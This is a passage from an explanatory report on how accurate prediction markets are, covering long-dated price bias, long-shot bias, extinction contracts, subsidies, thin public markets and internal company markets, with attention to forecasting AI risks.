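*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) turns this reasoning into a general model. Let β be what a dollar invested elsewhere would grow to by the time the contract settles, which is 1.28 in the five-year example. At a price *p*, risk-neutral traders buy Yes only if they put its probability above *p*β, and buy No only if they put the probability of Yes below 1 − (1 − *p*)β. Traders whose estimates fall between these two thresholds stay out of the market.

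The effect is larger for the more expensive contract, because it ties up more money. At a price of 80 cents and β = 1.1, a buyer must believe the event is more than 88% likely, eight points above the price, while someone betting against it need only believe it is less than 78% likely, two points below. More buyers than sellers drop out, so the price falls towards 50 cents. Below 50 cents the effect reverses, and unlikely events become overpriced. Page and Clemen prove that this happens for a wide range of belief distributions when β is slightly above 1.

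They tested the model on 1,787 markets from Intrade, an early exchange, all lasting about a month or more. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The bias was stronger more than 100 days before settlement, as the model predicts, but prices could also become more accurate over time because traders learn more.

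The model fails for prices close to zero or $1. If savings earn 5%, nobody motivated only by profit should trade a one-year contract below 5 cents or above 95 cents, but people did. Page and Clemen suggest that some traders enjoy gambling and others want to use the price to send a signal, and that these may be the only traders left at the extremes. A long-dated market on an AI catastrophe would probably trade at such extreme prices.

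For months, traders on Polymarket could pay about 96 cents for a contract that would pay $1 if Jesus Christ did not return in 2025. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, argue that such a price doesn't imply a 4% chance of the Second Coming. They treat a price as the probability multiplied by a discount for delayed payment, and estimate the discount from contracts that stayed above 90 cents for at least a week and had no large reversal afterwards. Traders seemed to require a return of roughly 3% to 7% a year. Near-certain contracts tended to be more underpriced the longer they had to run, and correcting for the discount removed between 48% and 88% of that tendency. The estimated return may be too high, because some of the outcomes were still slightly uncertain.

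Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest. Kalshi pays a variable rate, currently 3.5%, on cash and open positions for customers with an average balance of at least $250. The table shows the range within which an event with a 3% chance can be mispriced without giving traders a way to profit. The last column is for traders who earn 3.5% on their stake and reinvest the interest at 5%.

| Time to settlement | No interest on stakes | 3.5% interest on stakes |
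|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.9% to 7.6% | 3.0% to 4.4% |
| 5 years | 2.4% to 24% | 2.8% to 10% |
| 10 years | 1.8% to 40% | 2.5% to 18% |

Even with interest, a five-year price can be more than three times the true probability. In line with this, Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts traded closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, though the two exchanges differ in many other ways. Polymarket pays a 4% reward only on markets for 13 listed events, all about elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine.

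Intrade also paid interest, on balances above $20,000, but the bias remained. Page and Clemen's explanation is that skilled traders give up more than bank interest when they tie up money in a long-dated contract. Someone who makes 2% per trade can earn more than 10% by using the same money for five successive short-term trades. The people best able to correct a long-dated price may therefore have the strongest reason to trade something else.

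### Why long shots cost too much

Delayed payment is one cause of the favourite-longshot bias, the tendency of market prices to overstate unlikely events and understate likely ones. But Bürgi and colleagues found the bias on Kalshi in prices from the last ten days before a market closed, when traders lose little interest by waiting to be paid. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. Ignoring fees, a 5-cent contract with that return would pay out only about 2% of the time.

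Psychologists have offered two explanations. People may overestimate small probabilities, or they may know the odds and like bets with a small chance of a large win. Page and Clemen describe a third, in which people start by giving every listed outcome an equal chance and don't adjust far enough. With ten outcomes, each would start at 10%. This could affect a panel or staff survey as easily as a market, since the organiser decides how to divide up the possibilities.

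The bias can also arise when traders have no such quirks. Suppose their beliefs about an event are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, and each stakes $100 on whichever side looks better. The average belief is 10%, but supply and demand balance at 16.7 cents. At that price, an optimist's $100 buys 600 Yes contracts and a sceptic's buys only 120 No contracts, so it takes five sceptics to offset one optimist. Fees can add to the distortion. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* shows that a fee on winnings can separate the price from the true probability in a model where the two would otherwise be equal.

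Bürgi and colleagues could reproduce the Kalshi pattern by assuming that traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, tested other explanations on 588 million Polymarket trades. Buyers of long shots lost money at every level of experience, in markets without reported fees, and in events where betting against a long shot ties up less cash. So inexperience, fees and the cost of tying up money can't fully explain the pattern.

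That study also shows how hard it is to correct a price for the bias. Purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3% when the researchers weighted every contract equally, but gained 4.1% when they grouped related contracts by event and weighted every event equally. Long shots in sports made money whether the researchers weighted by contract or by dollars spent, while the result in technology depended on which they used. A reader who sees an AI catastrophe priced at 4 cents therefore has some reason to think the true probability is lower, but no reliable figure for how much lower.

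### Contracts on human extinction

Someone who correctly bets that humanity will go extinct can't collect the winnings. Hanson's design assumes that people can verify the outcome afterwards, and his argument about why people trade applies to those who care what their winnings will buy. If humanity goes extinct, a contract on extinction meets neither condition.

A Yes contract on human extinction is worthless to a trader who cares only about money they can spend, however likely extinction is. The No contract pays $1 in every future where anyone can spend it. If the contract settles in five years and the trader could earn 5% a year elsewhere, No is worth buying for less than 78 cents, which means a Yes price above 22%. That threshold is the same whether the trader puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% or 90%, so any Yes price between zero and 22% is compatible with any belief about extinction.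 A price above zero may reflect only the delay, or people who buy Yes to make a point.

Two people can get round this by exchanging money in advance. The one who doubts that extinction is coming pays now, and the other repays a larger sum later if humanity survives. But this is effectively a loan, so its terms also depend on how likely the borrower is to repay and how much each side wants cash today. Traders could instead bet on a smaller disaster that they and the exchange would survive. Someone would then have to estimate how often that disaster would lead to extinction, which the market price doesn't show.

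Using a panel instead of a market doesn't solve the problem of checking the answer. Extinction questions can be scored only if someone survives, so a forecaster who always says 0% will get a perfect Brier score on every extinction question that is scored.

### Subsidies

The usual remedy for thin trading is to pay people to take part. With Hanson's market maker, the patron can calculate the cost in advance. If the price starts at *p*₀ and ends at the true probability *p*, the traders together expect to win

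*b* × { *p* ln(*p*/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₀)] }

The expression in curly brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. *LOPMM* (2026) derives the same amount as the operator's average loss. The patron is in effect buying information at price *b* (*LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*). Everyone else can read the result for free, so each potential patron has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

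Suppose an expert would research a question for an expected profit of $5,000. If the research would move the price from 50% to a correct 80%, *b* has to be about $26,000, and the patron could lose at most $18,000. If it would move the price from 1% to a correct 3%, *b* has to be about $380,000. The patron still expects to lose only $5,000, but could lose $1.75 million if the event happened. Chen and Pennock proved in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) that no design can improve liquidity at every price for the same maximum loss, so a design that provides more liquidity near zero has to provide less at some other prices.

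Exchanges that match buyers and sellers can subsidise trading too. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* programme pays traders daily for keeping offers open near the midpoint between the bid and ask prices, and outsiders can sponsor a market by adding to the rewards. In *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh propose that AI developers, large technology companies and philanthropists sponsor markets on AI questions. They want markets on employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead, and on models' benchmark scores. The subsidies attract traders, who still risk their own money when they set the price. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh do not specify how large the subsidies would have to be.

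Capozzalo and Squiffs (2026) report in *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return* that an early user of Polymarket's sponsorship feature accidentally put $70,000 into rewards for the market on whether Jesus would return before 2027. The rewards attracted traders, and volume exceeded $29 million in 24 hours. These traders probably brought little new information about the question.

Subsidies also can't make a badly defined question answerable. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh require that a contract have an outcome anyone can check and use data that will still exist, measured the same way, when it settles. They warn against relying on one company's voluntary disclosures. A market on whether Anthropic's next model will cross the company's threshold for automated research would rely on such disclosures, and Anthropic could redefine the threshold before the contract settled.

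A subsidy also doesn't make people's errors independent. If every trader relies on the same system card, a larger reward will attract more people who have read it. The subsidy might pay for new tests, but only if outsiders can access the model. In an extinction market, a subsidy would do harm by rewarding people for pushing the price towards zero.

### A single well-informed trader

A market with one participant can still produce an accurate price. In Hanson's system, a risk-neutral trader who thinks an event is 80% likely expects to profit from every contract that costs less than 80 cents, so they keep buying until the price matches their belief. Siemroth argues that a few rich traders can have the same effect in an ordinary market, because people with more money to invest gain more from researching the question and can move the price further. In this model, forecasts can be accurate even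 if traders start out with biased opinions. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite research that offers some support from a real market. It found a small group of consistently skilled Polymarket traders whose trades preceded more accurate prices.

For this to work, the trader needs enough money to be comfortable with the risk. In the market with *b* = $100 and a price of 50%, suppose a trader correctly believes the probability is 80% and has the logarithmic utility described earlier. A trader with $1,000 in total stops buying when the price reaches 78%, but one with $100 stops at 66%. The forecast then stays 14 points too low even though the only participant knows the correct probability.

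The trader also needs someone to bet against, either a subsidised market maker or less informed people. The profit has to cover the cost of the research and beat what the money could earn elsewhere before the contract settles. And the trader must be free to trade, but on many questions about unreleased models, the best-informed people are the developer's own staff, who may have to keep what they know confidential.

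Even when all this holds, the forecast is only as good as one person's judgement. Someone who was confidently wrong, or who wanted to mislead, could have moved the price to 80% for the same $92. A price deserves more confidence if other people had the knowledge, money and time to bet against it and chose not to, but in a thin market there may have been no such people.

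## How accurate have low-volume public prediction markets been?

If thin trading makes prices less accurate, busy markets should have better records than quiet ones. Researchers have compared the two on several exchanges since the early 2000s. Some found busy markets more accurate, others found no difference, and a few results showed quiet markets to be more accurate.

### One-day contracts on TradeSports

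TradeSports was an online exchange whose contracts paid $10 if an event happened. For *Is Liquidity Related to Prediction Market Efficiency?*, Tetlock (2007) recorded its order books about every half-hour from March 2003 to October 2006. He studied contracts on one-day events, such as whether a baseball team would win or the Dow Jones index would rise by 50 points, and sorted them by spread, depth and volume. Markets in the lowest-volume group had traded only 10 to 100 contracts.

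Liquid contracts were no better calibrated than illiquid ones. The favourite-longshot bias was small overall. Prices for unlikely sports results were about 1.2 points too high, and prices for likely financial outcomes were about 2.2 points too low. Among financial contracts, the bias exceeded 6 points for those with the narrowest spreads but disappeared for those with the deepest order books, so traders could not identify the reliable prices from any single measure of liquidity.

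Prices also moved towards the outcome more slowly when liquidity was higher. Tetlock found this in both financial and sports contracts on TradeSports, which changed its rules in stages in autumn 2004, for example by cutting the smallest price step from 10 cents to 1 cent. The changes made financial contracts more liquid and sports contracts less liquid without affecting the events themselves, which helped him separate the effect of liquidity from that of news. He estimated that narrowing the spread from 4 points to 2 could stop a price of 55 from reaching 60 in the next half-hour.

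His explanation is that people leave offers standing when news breaks. Better-informed traders have to accept all the stale offers before the price can move, and a deep market has more of these offers. During busy spells of a game, traders who accepted standing offers made more than 1% on average at the expense of those who had posted them.

Anyone can watch a baseball game, so the few traders in a quiet market know almost as much as the many in a busy one. The extra money in a liquid market could add little information, and the delays lasted minutes. Liquidity can help more on a question that takes weeks of research, because it raises the reward for doing the research.

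Experiments with small markets have also led to a rule of thumb that about 16 traders are enough, but 16 traders can hold far fewer than 16 independent opinions. Random trades distorted prices on Manifold for weeks, but research cited in *Crowds Believe in You* found that the site's prices are well calibrated overall and about as accurate as those on traditional platforms. A site's overall record includes its busy markets, so it can be good even when many of the quietest markets are wrong.

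### Volume on Kalshi and Polymarket

In his Asterisk analysis, Dan Schwarz looked for markets that might help someone make a decision. He started with about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, mostly from January 2024 to March 2026. After dropping categories such as sports, cryptocurrency and weather, he used AI tools to select 6,797 potentially useful markets, of which 5,703 had settled. He scored their prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement.

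On both exchanges, Schwarz found that higher volume went with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. He found no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets. Schwarz suggests that entertaining topics attract badly informed traders first and that experts take time to arrive. The cost of tying up money may also contribute, since a market with a lot of money is more likely to include someone willing to commit it for months. Schwarz runs a company that provides AI forecasters, which compete with these markets, though he describes himself as a prediction market optimist.

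Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026), in *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, found a gap at a shorter horizon. Of the 1,000 Polymarket markets with the most volume, they scored the 679 that had settled yes or no and had a usable price from a week earlier. They ranked these markets by "attention", measured by volume, number of transactions and number of wallets. They counted a price as accurate if it was within 25 points of the outcome, so if the event happened, the price had to be at least 75 cents.

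In the top quarter for attention, 152 of 171 markets passed (89%), compared with 363 of the other 508 (71%). The typical error, calculated from averages, was 8 points in the first group and 18 in the second. But this test partly measures how many questions were already nearly decided, since a 60% forecast fails whatever happens, even if 60% was the right probability. The "low-attention" markets also had an average volume of nearly $6 million, so the comparison is between large markets and much larger ones.

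In a third study, *Polymarket-v1 Database*, Qin and Yang (2026) found contrary evidence. They looked for features of trading that predicted the Brier scores of 1,019 settled markets. The number of trades had no detectable relationship with the scores. Markets that were more expensive to trade in had smaller errors, and one extra cent of estimated spread was associated with a Brier score about 0.04 lower. Qin and Yang think high costs keep casual bettors out of specialised markets and leave the pricing to people who know the subject.

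Qin and Yang inferred from the scores that specialists were present but did not identify any, which makes this result less encouraging for thin markets on AI. Their calculation also lacked one of its other measures for five of the eight market categories, including science and technology, so the result applies mostly to politics, cryptocurrency and short-term price bets.

### How large is the favourite-longshot bias?

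Buyers of Kalshi contracts costing less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, as the previous section described. Bürgi and colleagues also checked whether this bias disappears in heavily traded markets. They split 46,282 contracts into five groups by total volume and fitted a line relating each contract's last price to its profit.

The line implies that 5-cent contracts paid out 2.8% of the time in the lowest-volume group, where volume averaged about $1,500, and 3.5% of the time in the highest-volume group, where it averaged about $281,000. The error was only about a third smaller at almost 200 times the volume. Most of the improvement came between the first group and the third, with no clear trend after that. Larger individual trades did not reduce the bias, and the group with the largest average trades had one of the strongest biases.

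Qin and Yang measured a far smaller bias on Polymarket. Contracts below 10 cents cost 5.2 cents on average and paid back about 0.2 cents less, a loss of roughly 4%. The two figures differ partly because Qin and Yang averaged over 35 million trades, so a market with a million trades counted a million times. On Kalshi, Bürgi and colleagues recorded at most one price per contract per day, which gives quiet markets much more influence. The Kalshi figure is therefore more relevant to prices in quiet markets.

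The size of the bias also depends on the subject and on how far away the event is. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades in 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts to estimate how far prices should move to match what happened. The calculation uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability that it fails to happen:

log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds implied by the price

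If prices are perfectly calibrated, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. When *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so unlikely events are overpriced and likely ones underpriced. The table applies Le's values of *b* for Kalshi to a price of 10 cents, with *a* set to 0 to show only the effect of prices being too close to 50% or too far from it.

| Subject | 12 to 24 hours before closing | More than a month before closing |
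|---|---|---|
| Politics | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sports | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| Weather | 11.9% | 4.7% |
| Cryptocurrency | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| Finance | 10.4% | 6.7% |
| Entertainment | 12.4% | 10.8% |

A day before closing, a 10-cent price is close to the true probability in most subjects. More than a month before closing, it could mean a probability anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Anyone correcting a long-dated price on an AI accident would have to choose one of these rows, and none is an obvious match. Le also estimates that about half the variation in *b* across subjects, horizons and trade sizes is noise.

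Political prices were the worst calibrated of the six subjects, but they had the best Brier score, 0.119, because their resolution was much higher than that of any other subject. Someone with a long record of such prices could correct for the miscalibration. A new market has no such record, so taking a price of 10 cents at face value could trigger a pause over a risk only a fifth as large as the price implies.

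### Election markets of different sizes

Crane and Strumpf scored Kalshi's prices for the 2024 US elections every day against the forecasts of FiveThirtyEight, a website that built statistical models from polls. This allows a comparison of busy and quiet markets against the same benchmark. Lower scores are better.

| Contests | Money traded on Kalshi | Kalshi's Brier score | FiveThirtyEight's Brier score |
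|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency, national | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.252 |
| Presidency, 56 state and district contests | $47.5 million | 0.041 | 0.053 |
| 19 Senate races | $10.1 million | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| Control of the House | $424,000 | 0.264 | 0.233 |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 |

Kalshi's advantage over FiveThirtyEight's polling model shrinks in markets with less money, and in the smallest it becomes a disadvantage. The district markets opened six days before the election and attracted less than $10,000 each. Kalshi beat the polling model in only four of the 24, and its prices scored barely better than the 0.250 that answering 50% every time would have earned. Few people were trading to correct these errors, although someone who trusted FiveThirtyEight and bet against Kalshi in the districts would have made 58 cents for every dollar staked, before fees.

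Crane and Strumpf warn that the House sample is too small to distinguish a thin-market effect from a week of unusually poor forecasts. The pattern across the whole table is also weaker than it looks, because all these elections took place on one day and a polling error in one state often appears in others. The 101 contests therefore amount to far fewer independent tests. The national race is a single event, in which any forecaster who gave Donald Trump a higher chance automatically scored better.

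Another study of the same elections seems to show the opposite. In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang (2025) analysed more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the campaign. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* quotes their main finding that 93% of markets on PredictIt predicted outcomes better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. PredictIt was much smaller than the other two and limited each trader's stake in a contract to $850.

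This measure gives a market at 55 cents the same credit as one at 95 cents, provided both are on the correct side. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) objects that it rewards cautious prices and penalises confident ones that turn out to be right. The exchanges also listed different questions, and PredictIt's may have been easier. Where Crane and Strumpf could compare prices for the same contest on the same days, PredictIt did a little worse than Kalshi in Georgia and Wisconsin (0.193 against 0.182) and clearly worse in the national race (0.219 against 0.185). So the smaller exchange was probably not more accurate. But Clinton and Huang found that exchanges priced identical contracts differently, so traders had not removed all the visible errors even with billions of dollars at stake.

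### Inflation and COVID

Kalshi's inflation markets are the best example of accurate prices with little money behind them. The contract on consumer prices described at the start had only $33.60 on offer at its best price. Schwarz reports that markets on larger outcomes such as recession and inflation had a median volume of $13,000 by the end of 2025, and that 85% of the money in that category went to markets on Federal Reserve interest rates.

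*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compares Kalshi's forecasts with the Bloomberg consensus, a survey of economists. For releases since 2022, Kalshi's average forecast of headline inflation on the day of release missed by 0.069 percentage points, compared with 0.081 for the survey. For inflation without food and energy, both missed by 0.070 points, and for unemployment the survey was slightly better (0.109 against 0.117). Most of these differences could easily be due to chance, but Kalshi was not significantly worse in any case.

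Traders in these markets could read the economists' forecasts and watch the prices of inflation swaps, which large institutions trade. A handful of traders can produce a good price by copying a good public forecast, so this success shows little about how well they would do without one. These sources were also least helpful for extreme outcomes. Diercks and colleagues report that contracts on these outcomes often traded so little that their prices went stale. In the first half of 2025, Kalshi prices at times implied much higher probabilities of inflation above 4% or a shrinking economy than a survey of professional forecasters did, though by midyear only the gap on inflation remained.

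Kalshi's COVID markets had a similar design. Soon after opening in July 2021, the exchange began listing weekly questions on case numbers and vaccinations, a use of prediction markets that experts had long recommended. The markets attracted an average of $8,000 each, and Schwarz reports several big misses. One contract was on whether German cases would exceed 35,000 for the week ending 28 December 2021. It traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and cases did exceed 35,000.

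A buyer at 3 cents would have made more than 32 times the stake, but in a market this small, offers near that price would soon have run out. An epidemiologist who saw the wave coming might have made a few hundred dollars, which is little reward for following a weekly contract for months.

One event that happened despite a price of 3% does not show that the market was miscalibrated, since about one in 33 events with that probability should happen. To judge calibration, we would need the results of all the COVID contracts at similar prices. Even those results would not be independent. A new variant raises cases in many countries for several weeks, so prices that had looked reliable all autumn could all be wrong at once. A hospital that used them to plan its staffing would then have had misleading forecasts in the few weeks when it most needed a warning.

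We also can't be sure that more money would have helped. Mancino and colleagues list comparable failures among Polymarket's 1,000 largest markets. A week before 28 February 2026, traders gave a 17% chance of US strikes on Iran by that date and a 1.9% chance that Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's supreme leader. Both happened. These markets had plenty of traders, so perhaps nobody outside a few governments could have done better. For the COVID contract, we can't tell whether there were no warning signs or the people who saw them never looked at the price.

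### Why the results conflict

Traders favour close, dramatic contests, which makes busy markets look less accurate than they are. Suppose every price on an exchange is perfectly calibrated. Quiet markets on near-certainties at 98 cents would have an average Brier score of about 0.02, and busy markets on even contests would have 0.25. A researcher who compared the scores would wrongly conclude that volume harms accuracy.

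How researchers weight markets can reverse a finding. In the data from Mancino and colleagues, 11% of busy markets failed the 25-point test, against 29% of the rest. Weighted by trading volume, busy markets failed more often, with failures making up 35% of their volume against 27% for the rest. The reversal comes largely from the two contracts on whether Trump or Kamala Harris would win the presidency. A week before the election, Trump's contract stood at about 67 cents, a reasonable price for a close race but below the 75-cent cutoff.

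The studies also leave out different markets and look at prices at different times:

| Study | What the researchers excluded | When they scored the price |
|---|---|---|
| Tetlock | Less than $100 traded or on offer, or a spread above 10 points | Shortly before or during a one-day event |
| Schwarz | Sports, cryptocurrency, weather and other categories he judged not useful | 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement |
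| Mancino and colleagues | All but the 1,000 largest markets | 7 days and 1 day before settlement |
| Bürgi and colleagues | Less than $1,000 traded, or a final spread above 20 cents | The last 10 days before closing |
| Le | Fewer than 10 trades, and prices below 5 or above 95 cents | At every trade |

Researchers have good reason to exclude the thinnest markets, since a market with two trades and a huge spread has no clear price. But this removes many of the markets where low volume should hurt accuracy most, so a finding that volume doesn't matter applies only above the cutoff. Scoring prices near the end also hides errors. By the last week, the answer is often widely known, and a price that was badly wrong for months may look excellent. Schwarz scored some prices as early as 90 days before settlement and found a benefit from volume in the long-lived markets.

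### Which markets resemble questions about AI safety?

The inflation markets are a poor guide to how accurate AI safety markets would be. A government agency publishes the answer every month, the number seldom changes abruptly, and professionals publish their own forecasts. A market on how soon a model could automate research would have none of these advantages. The House district markets are more comparable in one respect, because traders had little local polling or press coverage to rely on. But either candidate could plausibly have won these races, and the vote took place six days after the markets opened, while many AI safety questions concern small probabilities over several years.

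Prices near 0 or 100 cents are common on public exchanges. About two-thirds of the prices that Bürgi and colleagues collected were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents. Many of these contracts are on one of several candidates for the same prize, or on tomorrow's temperature. Thousands of such contracts settle, so researchers can count how often the long shots win. Contracts on a rare type of AI accident would accumulate very slowly. Even if the accident never happened, researchers would need 99 independent contracts to rule out a true rate of 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. With one contract for each of ten new models a year, that would take about a decade, and the models at the end would differ greatly from those at the start.

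Public exchanges also have few disputes about outcomes. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous, 2026) reports a dispute rate of only 0.31% across 802,863 settled Polymarket markets. The rate is low partly because an exchange can choose questions with an obvious source for the answer, such as who won a match or what the price of Bitcoin was. The question of whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher has no such source, and Anthropic says some of its own staff misread it.

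The COVID markets are probably the closest to a safety team's situation. They covered something that could change suddenly, the people who understood it best had little reason to trade, and a low price was falsely reassuring just before the change. However, they had an official count and settled within weeks. Schwarz sees evidence that prediction markets help people follow a known risk, but not that they detect a new one, because a story has to be big before it attracts enough traders. A dangerous ability in an unreleased model would be little known or secret when a warning would be most useful.

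Questions about AI catastrophes would run for years, so the closest match in duration is the group of markets that lasted 90 days or more, where Schwarz found that volume improves accuracy. In five of Le's six subjects, prices more than a month before closing were also further from the true frequencies than prices a day before closing. Thin trading is therefore likely to harm accuracy more in markets on AI catastrophes than it did in Tetlock's one-day contracts.

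## How accurate have prediction markets inside organisations been?

Internal prediction markets have usually been more accurate than their organisations' existing forecasts, though often by a small margin. In 1990, Robin Hanson built what was probably the first such market, for 18 participants at a software startup. Most later trials covered sales, deadlines and economic statistics, where outcomes are known within weeks or months. The table shows the main comparisons.

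| Market | Traders | Forecasts compared | Compared with | Market's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett-Packard, 1996–97 | 20 to 26 | 8 sales forecasts | Official forecast | 10% smaller |
| Google, 2005–07 | 1,465 | 52 markets on demand | Ranges set by a product manager | 15% smaller |
| Ford, 2010 | 902 | 78 weekly sales forecasts | Official forecast | 14% smaller |
| Koch Industries, 2008–13 | 57 | 481 markets on economic figures | Ranges or thresholds set by an expert | 4% to 5% smaller |
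| US intelligence agencies, 2012–14 | Several hundred regulars | 99 questions | Analysts' reports | 27% smaller |

The typical error for Google, Ford and Koch is the square root of the mean squared error. The published results use the mean squared error itself, which makes the gains look larger. Ford's market, for example, cut the mean squared error by about a quarter but the typical error by only 14%.

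### Sales at Hewlett-Packard

*Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) describes 12 markets at Hewlett-Packard, each with 7 to 26 active traders. Most traders worked in marketing or finance and knew different things about customers and prices. The organisers added about five people from the company's research laboratory who knew little about the products, to give the others someone to trade with. Each market split the possible results into eight to ten ranges, with a contract for each range that paid $1 if the result fell inside it. Trading ran for a week, at lunchtime and overnight.

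Hewlett-Packard had an official forecast for eight of the 12, and the market was closer in six. The market's average error was 20%, compared with 22% for the official forecast. For one product, the market predicted sales of 1,794 units and the official forecast was 1,838, but the company sold only 1,152. Traders and official forecasters probably shared the same wrong expectations. They may also have influenced each other, since Chen and Plott heard that the company had more than once used the market as an input to its official forecast.

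The market was better at predicting whether sales would be above or below the official forecast. In all eight cases, it put more than half of its probability on the correct side. If the cases were independent, the chance of doing this by luck would be 1 in 256. But six of the eight came from two rounds of trading, so that figure overstates the evidence.

The three smallest markets had no official forecast for comparison. Two with 12 traders missed by 49% and 53%, and one with seven traders missed by 10%. Markets this small may not be the best way to combine opinions. *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups* (Chen, Fine and Huberman, 2001) measured each participant's attitude to risk in laboratory experiments and used it to weight their predictions. The combined forecast was far more accurate than either the market or the best participant.

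Intel later ran a long trial of a related betting system. According to *A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation* (2017), the system's sales forecasts were very accurate, especially in the short term, and often beat the company's own.

### Google, Ford and Koch

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) is the largest study of company markets. Ford provides the fairest test, because its experts forecast weekly sales for a living and few of the traders could see their forecasts. The market was more accurate than the experts, but with only 78 forecasts, covering six vehicle models over 13 weeks, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.104). The experts also knew things the traders didn't. The combination that best fitted actual sales gave the market a weight of 0.67 and the experts 0.38, so Ford would have done better to use both.

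Google and Koch had no official forecasts to compare with the markets, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz used the judgement of the expert who set up each betting question. The expert divided the possible outcomes into ranges that seemed equally likely, or picked a threshold with an even chance of being exceeded, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz took the middle as the expert's forecast. The markets' advantage over these forecasts is statistically clear at both companies, but someone setting up a betting question may put in less effort than a professional forecaster.

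Koch's markets were well calibrated from the start, even though they were very thin, with 57 traders and an average of nine trades per market. Nearly all of them were about events outside the company, such as inflation, commodity prices and elections, so traders could draw on public forecasts, as Kalshi's inflation traders did. Koch's staff also had no control over the results and less reason to be hopeful about them.

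Ford's markets on new car features were much less accurate. Traders bet on whether a feature would reach a set level of interest in a focus group. Prices averaged almost 11 points too high over the first 15 days. Features with mixed support among employees seem never to have reached the required level, even though their contracts traded near 50%. The error was just as clear in contracts that had already traded 100 times, so thin trading can't be the whole explanation.

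Ford later said that it had rejected an in-car vacuum and a branded bike carrier because of trading in these markets. Prices were generally too high, so a low price was a fair reason to drop a feature, but a price of 60% would have been a poor reason to build one.

### Intelligence analysts

US intelligence agencies ran a play-money market for their staff, with thousands of participants. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) took 99 forecasts from 41 reports by leading analysts and posted them as questions on the market. The reports used phrases such as "we cannot rule out", so five other experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The market's prices were 30 percentage points from the outcome on average, compared with 42 for the reports.

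Part of this gap comes from vague writing in the reports. At least two people read the reports for 83 of the questions, and on 22 of those their estimates of the probability the report implied differed by 50 percentage points or more. The readers' own guesses before they opened the reports were more accurate than the probabilities they inferred from the reports.

The market also had fresher information, because its questions were posted 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. Stastny and Lehner doubt that this explains much of the market's lead. The lead was smaller when the delay was longer, and letting readers take recent events into account reduced the reports' error only from 42 points to 39.

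The market beat the reports but was not well calibrated. Only four of the 15 events it gave a 60% to 80% chance happened. Of all 99 events, 18 happened, so someone who answered 18% every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.15. Using the middle of each 20-point band as the forecast gives the market a score of about 0.14 and the reports 0.22. The market therefore did barely better than the base rate, which nobody knew in advance.

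The market did, however, separate likely events from unlikely ones. All six events with forecasts above 80% happened, compared with only one of the 33 with forecasts below 20%. About a third of the market's Brier score came from poor calibration. Fully correcting that would have lowered the score from 0.14 to about 0.10, but the correction requires a record of settled questions.

The Good Judgment Project, which combined the estimates of volunteer forecasters, was a stronger rival to the market than written reports were. It outperformed the intelligence community in a study by Goldstein and colleagues. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* attributes part of that lead to the project's formula for weighting forecasts, which worked better than a market price.

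### Optimism about the employer

Staff trading in Google's internal prediction markets were too optimistic about the company. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that in markets with two outcomes, the better outcome for the company traded at an average of 46% but, weighted by trades, happened only about 20% of the time. The bias was strongest in markets on whether projects would finish on schedule. Markets on demand for Google's products showed no clear optimism, so staff seem to have misjudged their own work more than customer demand.

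Optimism also rose and fell with the share price. After Google's shares rose by 2%, about a normal day's movement, prices for outcomes that were good for the company were 3 to 4 points higher. The effect disappeared after a day. If the higher prices had reflected real news about the projects, they should have lasted, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz think they reflected a change in mood.

New employees were more optimistic than longer-serving ones. Most of the new employees had come straight from university and may have treated Google's targets as forecasts, even though Google advised teams to set goals they would meet about 65% of the time.

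People working on a project and their friends made about 10% of the trades and tended to take the optimistic side. They may have been overconfident, or reluctant to bet against their team or their manager's plans. Trading records can't fully separate these explanations. But optimism rose on days when the company's stock did well, which suggests that much of it was sincere, since someone who was only trying to please a manager would have no reason to be more optimistic on those days.

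Google's staff were willing to bet against their bosses at least once. The company had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders gave it very little chance of succeeding. An executive told a company-wide meeting, "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company." Management changed the plan and made the hire that quarter. This is one anecdote about a goal that everyone could see was failing, so it doesn't show that people would bet as freely against a popular project.

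### Which biases faded

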